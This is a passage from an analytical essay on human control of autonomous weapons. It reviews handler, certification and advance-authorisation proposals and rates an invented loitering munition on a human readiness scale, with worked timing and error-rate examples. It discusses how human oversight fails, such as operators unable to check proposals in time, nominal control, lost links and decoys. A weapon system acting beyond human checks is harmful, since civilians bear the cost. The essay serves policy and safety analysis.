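A handler would be accountable for what the AI system does, as a dog's handler is for the dog. The handler would start working with the system while engineers were still training it, see what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether to "take off the leash". If an officer ordered a mission that put too many civilians at risk, the handler would have to halt the strike. Afterwards the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

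This places the duty to refuse on someone who knows the system well, which is valuable when the officer giving the order doesn't. But the handler of a fast weapon can exercise judgment only until release, so the handler is also deciding in advance, though closer to the event.

The approach depends on whether familiarity leads to good predictions. Wood says that owners may trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that they don't always predict its behaviour as well. A weapon handler with the same confidence would be dangerous, especially since people may check a reliable machine less over time. Retraining the weapon could also make the handler's experience immediately out of date.

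Wood accepts that the analogy has limits. One fault can spread through a whole network of machines, which can't happen with dogs. Soldiers may also become too attached to machines that are meant to be expendable. One bomb-disposal soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. As a remedy, Wood suggests pairing handlers with a particular AI program, which survives when the vehicle carrying it is destroyed.

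### Certifying the weapon

On 14 April 1994, American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds. A controller on an American radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter, but the colleague on the same plane who was in contact with the fighters didn't know. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

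Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) uses this case against the demand for real-time human control. Its author flew fighters for the US Navy before becoming a professor of robotics, and argues that people under time pressure overlook relevant information. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. The author would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers:

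- A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions.
- Manufacturers and the military prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances, and that it responds to changes and respects the rules of engagement.

The author thinks militaries would be obliged to use any weapon that passed. The US government should also stop indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents, so that they have a stake in the result.

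The author considered the Tomahawk cruise missile good enough against well-mapped, static targets such as buildings. The author did not consider weapons that used machine learning to find moving targets good enough, because vision models failed on vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side. That assessment dates from 2019, and only new tests could show whether current models would pass. The author admits a more lasting problem, which is that engineers did not know how to test for errors in conditions they had not foreseen. A weapon could therefore outperform human crews in extensive tests and still do worse than them in a situation the tests did not cover.

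Moving a decision earlier gives people more time, but even careful people can still make mistakes. In 1999, during NATO's campaign in Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review failed to catch the error, even though the planners had the time that the F-15 pilots lacked. Technology and Society presents this as a case with clear accountability.

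### Facts that arise after the signature

The commander of the harbour vessel could weigh only what she knew at 1 a.m., which did not include the rescue launch. The most serious objection to all of these proposals is that a decision made in advance can't account for what the commander doesn't yet know. For Asaro, proportionality is a judgment about a particular situation, so a judgment about situations of that type can't replace it. Devitt acknowledges a military version of the problem. She quotes the Prussian general Moltke on how little of a plan survives the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and recalls that a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British troops at Goose Green in the Falklands War.

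Wood replies that this is true of every weapon, because circumstances can change even between firing a bullet and its impact. But a bullet's flight may last a second, while the harbour directive lasts most of a night. He accepts that precautions must increase with distance in time and space. His thermostat example also shows what precautions can't do. In it, a user who can change the setting only in the morning forgets that a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is coming to a meeting. The user is to blame for forgetting, but if the colleague had come unannounced, he would have been just as cold and nobody would have been to blame.

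Narrow limits make such surprises rarer, but they help more with distinction than with proportionality. A commander can choose an area where she expects no civilians, which leaves little to weigh. But she can't decide in advance how many bystanders' lives a warship is worth, because that depends on who the bystanders are and what losing the ship would mean at the time. Advance decisions are therefore easiest to defend where the weighing would have been trivial.

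An expiry time limits how old the commander's judgment can be when the vessel acts on it. She signed at 1 a.m. and the permission ends at 6 a.m., so the limit here is five hours. Having to sign again each night would give her a reason to recheck the harbour, although after a month she might sign without checking.

Recall is the best reply, because it lets a person take account of the new fact. The watch officer can suspend the directive when she hears the ferry's distress call, but only if she hears about the launch in time and the radio link holds. The designers must also choose what the vessel does when the link fails. If it stops firing, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the radio, but if it keeps firing, jamming prevents recall. Only preset limits and an expiry time restrain a weapon designed to operate out of contact, and evidence from medicine suggests that planners overestimate how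 much they can foresee.

### Sharing the responsibility

Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University and Oxford, rejects weapons that nobody can override after activation. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design one when they could include an override. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention an obvious reason, which is that the enemy may cut the connection. But Miller accepts supervised weapons in three situations, provided that there is no workable alternative in which people approve each attack:

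- The supervisors have enough time and information to judge every engagement.
- The attackers are too numerous to judge one by one, but the supervisors can decide whether to begin the response and can stop it at any point. Miller doesn't require a separate judgment about each attacker.
- A single attacker comes too fast for an informed judgment and civilians are nearby, but letting it through would kill far more of them.

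The harbour attack is an example of the second situation. Miller calls the second and third situations moral dilemmas, whose answers may vary from one military setting to another. In the third, someone could physically press the override but couldn't know whether they should, so this weapon seems little different from the ones he would ban.

Miller places responsibility for such cases on the commanders who jointly decide to deploy the weapon. In his account, people share responsibility when each knowingly contributes to a common end. Suppose a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each of them is morally responsible for the man's death, jointly with the others. Under military rules, only the commander might be formally responsible.

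Where the rules leave nobody formally responsible, Miller would redesign the roles. He thinks a military that expects attacks too fast to judge should plan for them and make deciding in advance part of certain commanders' duties. He would also consider holding whole units criminally liable after very bad outcomes, with heavier punishment for commanders than for their subordinates.

Devitt would rather tie each action to specific people, because other states need to see who is responsible for an act of war. The two views are compatible if a named commander signs and the people who informed her are responsible for what they told her. In the harbour case, the commander would answer for the limits, and her staff for telling her that the area was closed. The watch officer would answer for failing to suspend the directive only if she had heard about the launch in time. Without this division, everyone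 involved could easily use shared responsibility as an excuse.

### Testing the person who authorises

Like Deveraux's framework, a human readiness assessment would have to test the people who make decisions before launch as well as the operator at the console. The tests in this table are an interpretation of what each proposal would require.

| Proposal | People to test | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
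| Advance control directive | The commander who signs, with her advisers | Whether she can predict what the weapon will do in scenarios she has not seen |
| Extension of the user's will | Whoever sets the limits | Whether the limits keep the weapon away from objects it confuses with targets, and whether the user turns down unsuitable missions |
| Changing division of tasks | Operators and supervisors | How well they decide just after a handover, and whether they have enough time and information |
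| Humans as handlers | Handlers | Whether they predict failures better than people who did not take part in training, and refuse unsafe missions when a superior gives the order |
| Human certification | Target reviewers, and crews for comparison | How many planted wrong coordinates the reviewers catch, and how the weapon's errors compare with the crews' on the same cases |
| Joint responsibility | The whole chain of command | Whether a warning known to one person reaches the person who can act on it |

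Suppose testers show the commander 40 new scenarios under the harbour directive and ask whether the vessel will fire in each. She predicts 38 correctly. If she expected the vessel to fire on drone boats in the other two and it didn't, the directive leaves a gap in the defence. If it fired on civilian launches she expected it to spare, she signed a permission she didn't understand, despite scoring 95%. The team should then change the limits or the way the software explains them, and test again.

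The scenarios should include bad information. Devitt describes a military simulator plug-in that makes sensors inaccurate and delays or corrupts messages. It still needed development when she wrote, but a tool like it could show whether commanders' predictions remain accurate when spray covers the camera or the radio fails.

A human readiness level would not cover the individual officer who authorises the weapon's use, so she would need a separate assessment. Devitt suggests that states could set benchmarks for individual commanders, for example in reasoning about probabilities, and assess commanders against them in training and after operations.

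## Rating a hypothetical autonomous weapon level by level

It is unclear whether anyone has published a human readiness rating for a weapon with autonomous functions. None of the six examples in HFES's 2021 draft is an autonomous weapon. They are the pilot's helmet display, a later upgrade of that display, two versions of the emergency dispatch software, a leadership course for new Army officers, and a robot that crawls over aircraft so that inspectors can look for metal fatigue. Savage-Knepshield used the scale on four Army programs, which deal with command and control of artillery. The weapon in this section and all of its numbers are therefore invented.

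### Twelve munitions and one operator

A loitering munition, such as the Harpy, is a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In the example, one soldier at a ground station watches twelve of these munitions as they search for mobile rocket launchers. When the software finds what looks like a launcher, it proposes an attack and starts a countdown.

The army can choose between two rules for the weapon. Under an approval rule, a munition attacks only if the operator approves. Under a veto rule, it attacks when the countdown ends unless she has stopped it. The army plans to use the veto rule, which makes this an operator-supervised weapon. War on the Rocks notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

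The army has flown this munition for years with one operator for each, but having one person supervise twelve is new. HFES's inspection robot is a similar case. It had already served on another mission, but its developers had never evaluated it comprehensively with users, so its HRL was far below its TRL. The team had to work through every level for the new job, although it could shorten some by reusing earlier work.

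### The added question at each level

The draft standard has no question about the operator's authority, so this table adds one at each level. The last three columns are an interpretation and do not come from HFES.

| Level | What the standard asks for | Added question about authority | Evidence that would answer it | What would stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRL 1 | Basic research on human abilities and limits | Can one person judge several possible attacks at once? | Research on divided attention, vigilance and automation bias | No relevant research exists and nobody has funded any |
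| HRL 2 | Guidelines, first task descriptions, performance measures | Which decisions belong to a person, and to whom? | A list that assigns each decision to a role, and a review of incidents with older systems | The list describes the operator's job only as "monitoring" |
| HRL 3 | Requirements drawn from users' tasks and decisions | What must the operator find out before an attack, and how long does that take? | Task analysis, timed trials of the check, a written pass mark | The requirement promises "enough time" without a number |
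| HRL 4 | Models, mock-ups, comparison of designs | Is there time for every check, and what happens to proposals that nobody reaches? | The total checking time for the busiest two minutes | The checks need more time than the operator has |
| HRL 5 | Prototype tests with people from outside the design team | Do operators catch wrong proposals? | The share of planted errors they catch, and logs of the camera views they open | They miss the pass mark or approve without looking |
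| HRL 6 | Realistic simulation that includes rare events | Can operators still refuse when a superior is impatient, the radio link drops or the enemy uses decoys? | The same planted errors with and without each difficulty | The catch rate falls below the pass mark under any of them |
| HRL 7 | Final development system in an operational environment | Does a stop order reach the munition in time? | Field trials that time the order from the button to the munition | Munitions dive before the order arrives |
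| HRL 8 | Production system in mission operations | Do the unit's own orders leave the decision with the operator? | Rules of engagement, exercises with the real chain of command, interviews | Officers punish refusals, or crews skip the check |
| HRL 9 | Operational use with monitoring | Do operators still decide after months of use? | Refusals, checking times, near misses, planted errors in training | Results below the pass mark suspend the veto rule |

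An expert could ask these questions with only a slightly broad reading of the standard. The committee defines the operational environment to include organisational structures, rules and procedures, and from HRL 1 onward it counts leaders and decision-makers among the possible users. At HRL 8 it asks experts to look for differences between how tasks were planned and how people perform them. If crews habitually approved proposals based on the label alone, this comparison should reveal it.

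HRL 9 is harder to use as a check, because problems in service don't lower the rating. The suspension in the table's last row would therefore have to come from the army's own rules. The committee notes that the office that developed a system may disband soon after fielding, leaving a separate team to monitor it.

### Six proposals in two minutes

At HRL 3, the team times the operator's check, which takes 35 seconds. She needs 5 seconds to read the label and location, 12 to look at the vehicle through a second camera, 10 to search for people nearby, and 8 to compare the location with a map of friendly troops and protected buildings.

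At HRL 4, the team simulates a moving enemy rocket battery, and the software proposes six attacks in 120 seconds. A proper check takes 35 seconds, so the operator would need 210 seconds to check all six. She completes three in 105 seconds, which leaves too little time for a fourth.

What happens to the three proposals she has not checked depends on the rule. Suppose that one of the six is wrong, that it is equally likely to be any of them, and that a proper check catches an error 80% of the time. Half of the time, the wrong proposal is among the three she checks, and she misses it in a fifth of those cases, which gives a 10% chance of a wrong attack. The other half of the time, it is among the three she doesn't reach:

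- Under the approval rule, the three munitions keep circling. The chance of a wrong attack stays at 10%, but on average two and a half real launchers go unanswered and may fire or drive away.
- Under the veto rule, all three munitions attack when the countdown ends. The chance of a wrong attack is 10% + 50% = 60%.
- Under the approval rule with an operator who uses her last 15 seconds to press "approve" three times, the chance is also 60%.

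An approval rule therefore protects people only if the operator is willing to leave proposals unanswered. If her commander blames her for keeping a launcher waiting, she will probably approve proposals just to clear the queue, and the rule will work much like a veto.

The calculation also assumes that every proposal stays open until the end of the two minutes. If each had its own 20-second countdown, the munition would attack before she could finish a 35-second check, and she could veto an attack only on suspicion. The weapon therefore needs a long enough countdown as well as a slow enough average pace.

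The team has several ways to restore the time:

| Change | Checking time needed | Operator time available | Proposals left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 35 = 210 s | 120 s | 3 |
| Six munitions, which make three proposals | 3 × 35 = 105 s | 120 s | 0 |
| A second operator | 6 × 35 = 210 s | 2 × 120 = 240 s | 0 |
| One proposal every 35 seconds | 6 × 35 = 210 s | 210 s | 0 |
| Narrower targets, with four proposals and a 25-second check | 4 × 25 = 100 s | 120 s | 0 |

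Halving the number of munitions works only if it halves the number of proposals. Six munitions might still find six launchers if the battery drove past in a column, so limiting proposals would be more reliable than limiting munitions. Adding a second operator preserves the weapon's firepower but requires another trained soldier, and the screen must be clearly divided so that one operator is responsible for each proposal. Slowing the weapon down gives launchers more time to escape. It also leaves the operator no spare time at 35 seconds, although the software could avoid this by delaying each new proposal and its countdown until the operator has finished with the last one.

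Narrower targets help because the software makes fewer proposals and each takes less time to check. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) says that operators of older defensive weapons with fixed, simple target profiles, such as projectiles in the sky, are more likely to understand what might trigger an attack. Those operators are also on site, so they notice changes around them and can switch the weapon off. The operator in the example sees the target area only through cameras. If the army limited the munitions to launchers with raised tubes in an area that residents had left, she would have less to look for, but she would still depend on the software to recognise a raised tube and on someone else's word that the residents had gone.

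Every change except the slower pace leaves only a little spare time. With two operators, each spends 105 of the 120 seconds on checks. A 20-second radio call would leave one of them 100 seconds, enough for only two checks, so one proposal would again go unchecked.

### TRL 8 with HRL 5

Suppose the army adds the second operator, so the weapon meets HRL 4. Soldiers from outside the design team then try a prototype station and catch 80% of the planted errors, the pass mark, so the weapon meets HRL 5. Meanwhile, the engineers have finished and thoroughly tested the munitions, so the technology is at TRL 8.

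The human side lags by three levels. HFES's draft rates this combination very high risk, its highest category, in both the text and the chart. The program has skipped the realistic simulation, field trials and tests in mission operations that would have included impatient superiors, lost links and late stop orders. The engineering design is already complete, so if a simulation now shows that the station keeps displaying an old picture for eight seconds after the link drops, the engineers will have to reopen finished software to fix it.

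The manager could pause technical work until the tests with operators catch up. The army could also field the weapon with restrictions, such as six munitions and the approval rule. This would be safer, but the HRL 5 tests used twelve munitions and a veto, so the army would have little evidence about the restricted version either. The draft advises against a large gap but doesn't forbid fielding a weapon with one.

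The risk category can easily mislead outsiders. The committee describes it as a risk to the program and to the system's human users, so it does not cover people in the target area. If the team later completed HRL 8, the matrix would show low risk even if the pass mark had been a 50% catch rate and the munitions fairly often attacked the wrong vehicles.

### New targeting software

Suppose the team completes the tests and the weapon enters service at HRL 9. A year later, engineers retrain the targeting software so that it also recognises launchers under camouflage nets. The station and its controls stay the same.

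In the draft, HFES has the upgraded helmet display go through every level again, starting at HRL 1, with a shorter version of the work at each. Upgrades usually count as a new development effort, possibly with a new team that starts from the old reports. For the munitions, this would mean roughly the following:

1. At HRLs 1 to 3, the experts ask whether the change brings new risks and update the task analysis. Most of this is paperwork, though they would have to time the check again, since a vehicle under a net may take longer to recognise.
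2. At HRL 4, they add up the checking time again. The new software finds more launchers and proposes eight attacks in two minutes. Even if a check still takes 35 seconds, the operators need 280 seconds and have 240 between them. They complete three checks each, and two proposals go unchecked.
3. At HRLs 5 to 8, they repeat the tests with operators. The planted errors must include mistakes typical of the new software, such as a farm trailer under a tarpaulin.
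4. At HRL 9, monitoring starts again for the new version.

The improved software thus fails at HRL 4, because it undoes the gain from the second operator. The old version remains at HRL 9, and the new one stays at HRL 3 until the team finds more time, perhaps by holding back proposals.

The army might also decide that retraining doesn't count as an upgrade. HFES's example involves new optics and new information on the display, and the draft doesn't specify what to do when only a model's behaviour changes. A sensible minimum would be to repeat the time calculation and the planted errors after every retraining, because both depend directly on what the software proposes.

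### NATO's life-cycle approach

The NATO research group HFM-330 spent four years on human control of military AI. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, builds on that work but is not official British policy. Devitt and van Diggelen belonged to HFM-330, so the group's support for deciding in advance is not independent of their own proposals.

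The group describes human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. It divides this ability into six dimensions, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree. For each dimension, the group drafted example requirements that engineers could put in a contract, but it left the pass marks as placeholders in square brackets, such as "[sufficient time]". The second column gives values for them for the invented weapon.

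| Dimension of control | Possible requirement for the munitions |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can approve, reject or postpone every proposal |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | A stop order works until 3 seconds before impact, and operators can shrink the search area at any time |
| Time to decide | At least 35 seconds for each proposal, and no countdown before an operator opens it |
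| Understanding of the situation | Operators correctly report whether people are near the target in 95% of test cases |
| Understanding of the system | Operators can tell at any moment whether the approval rule or the veto rule applies |
| Ability to predict the system | Operators correctly predict what a munition will do in 38 of 40 new scenarios |

The fifth requirement might have helped Patriot's tactical director in April 2003.

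The NATO group's life cycle starts with law, policy and military culture, and continues through design, testing, training, mission planning and the mission itself to a debriefing that feeds back into the earlier stages. It therefore covers the rules under which the operator works and the planning of a particular mission, both of which the readiness scale largely leaves out. Under one example requirement, the operator would need enough information before releasing the munitions to understand what the area will probably be like during the period in which the system "will act outside of human supervision". Boardman and McNeish, like Devitt, accept that control in advance may sometimes be the only feasible option.

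They also discuss "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy or to take the blame. Under the veto rule, the single operator would have little more than nominal control over the three attacks she never checked.

The readiness scale's advantage is its fixed order. The NATO stages form a loop, with no level at which a weapon has to wait, and a manager can't use them to look up how far the work on control lags behind the engineering. A program could combine the two approaches by writing the NATO requirements, with numerical values, into its plans at HRL 3 and testing the weapon against them at each later level. Boardman and McNeish want similar requirements to guide both the design and the acceptance tests, though they do not mention the readiness scale.

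They also point out that control over several connected systems can be lost even when control over each one is sound, and neither approach solves this problem. Suppose an operator rejects a truck because she sees a red cross on its roof. A neighbouring group of munitions then finds the same truck and proposes it as a target to its own operator, who sees it from the side and doesn't know about the rejection. Both stations might have an excellent rating. At HRL 3, the readiness standard covers what information people and machines need to share, which would expose the fault if the team included the neighbouring group in its analysis. But a contractor that sells only one kind of munition may have no reason to include that group.

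### Objections to rating such a weapon

A single number can hide a failure in the one condition that matters. The munitions might have clear displays and rested crews, but receive a stop order too late. Requiring a "yes" to every relevant question doesn't help if the expert never asks about the operator's authority. For software that a team builds in small pieces, HFES suggests reporting the percentage of the system at each level, for example 30% at HRL 6 and 20% at HRL 5. Even this could mislead for a weapon, since the stop function might be 1% of the code. Separate results for each condition of control would be more useful.

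Another worry is that programs rate themselves. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for certification before the military awards a contract, so that outsiders can review the design choices and so that Congress and the military have the same evidence about where a system is likely to fail. Only a prototype may exist at that stage, so the outsiders could examine the results up to about HRL 6 and would have to return for the production version. They might also know less about the weapon than its designers. In the example, an outsider with the software's log could still discover, without inside knowledge, that 210 seconds of checks don't fit into 120 seconds.

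A high rating might also make people comfortable with a weapon that should not exist. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that placing a human "in or on the loop" reassures us that people are sufficiently involved and ultimately accountable. An "HRL 8" certificate could have the same effect, probably more strongly, because it looks like a measurement. A minister could cite it in parliament without mentioning that nobody had tested whether operators dare to refuse. Supporters can reply that a published HRL of 5 would give critics of the munitions a much better case than a general suspicion would, and that an army that wanted to field a bad weapon could do so without any rating. Ratings seem likely both to reassure the public and to help critics, and which effect dominates depends on whether anyone outside the program can read the evidence behind the number.

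Critics may also say that tests leave out a clever enemy and broken communications, though they are only partly right about communications. HFES's description of the HRL 7 tests for its dispatch software includes radio dead zones, satellite navigation failures and wrong vehicle locations. A similar test of the munitions could jam the link for 30 seconds. Each operator would then have 90 seconds left and complete two checks, so two of the six proposals would go unchecked. The munitions with unchecked proposals would wait under the approval rule, but under the veto rule they would attack unless the designers had made them hold fire whenever the link was down.

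The point about the enemy is stronger because an enemy, unlike a dead zone, can try to deceive the operators. The draft covers hostile action mainly as a danger to the system's own users and contains little about deception. An enemy who learned that two operators can check six proposals in two minutes might set out six decoys and then move the real launchers. Under the veto rule, he could also use decoys to provoke an unchecked attack on a civilian truck. A team playing the enemy could try this in a simulation, which would suit the directive's demand for tests against an adaptive opponent, but the real enemy will have years to watch the weapon.

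The last objection is that the standard sets no pass mark for judgment. The invented weapon shows why a universal one would be hard to choose. Suppose a reviewer finds a catch rate of 80% too low and insists on 95%, which operators reach only by spending 50 seconds on each check. Each then completes two checks in two minutes, so four of the six proposals receive a check and two do not. With one wrong proposal among the six, the results are:

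- 80% catch rate, all six checked: the chance of a wrong attack is 20%.
- 95% catch rate, four checked, veto rule: the chance is 4/6 × 5% + 2/6 × 100%, or about 37%.
- 95% catch rate, four checked, approval rule, the other two left waiting: the chance is 4/6 × 5%, or about 3%.

The stricter standard makes the weapon more dangerous under the veto rule and much safer under the approval rule. A pass mark therefore has to cover the whole arrangement, including what happens to unchecked proposals. This is a good argument against a universal pass mark, but each program still has to set its own, because otherwise an expert could call any catch rate satisfactory after seeing the results.

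### What a revision could mend

HFES could repair a good deal of this when it reviews the standard. The general text has to serve office software and leadership courses as well as weapons, so the additions might fit best in an annex for systems that can use force. It could require programs to:

- name the person who decides on each attack, and test that person's time, information and freedom to refuse;
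- record the pass marks before the tests begin, with approval from someone outside the program;
- report the result for each condition of control next to the HRL;
- bring in raters from outside the program by HRL 6;
- test lost links, decoys and floods of proposals, and state what the weapon does when nobody answers;
- repeat the time calculation and the planted errors whenever the targeting software changes;
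- assess the danger to people in the target area separately from the risk to the program.

None of these changes requires new science. They would take time and money, particularly the outside raters and the repeated tests, and managers of a program on a tight schedule would have a reason to argue that their system falls outside the annex.

A technical committee can't decide how many wrong attacks are acceptable. Whether a 20% chance is tolerable depends on what the launchers would hit if they survived and who might be in the truck that the software mistook for a launcher. Governments and commanders are responsible for that choice, and human factors engineers have no special authority to make it for them. Rewording the standard can't resolve Asaro's objection either. If he is right that a machine must never be given the authority to kill, the veto rule is wrong even for operators who catch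 every planted error.

A revised standard would also have limited influence in wartime. The army could test the munitions for years under the approval rule and legitimately earn an HRL 8. Days into a war, a colonel whose troops were under rocket fire could then switch the station to the veto rule, which may take only a menu and a password. The annex could require a separate rating for each rule, and the engineers could lock the veto rule until the weapon had earned a rating under it. But commanders improvised with Patriot within days of the Tornado's loss, and commanders in a future war would probably ask the engineers to unlock the veto rule early.
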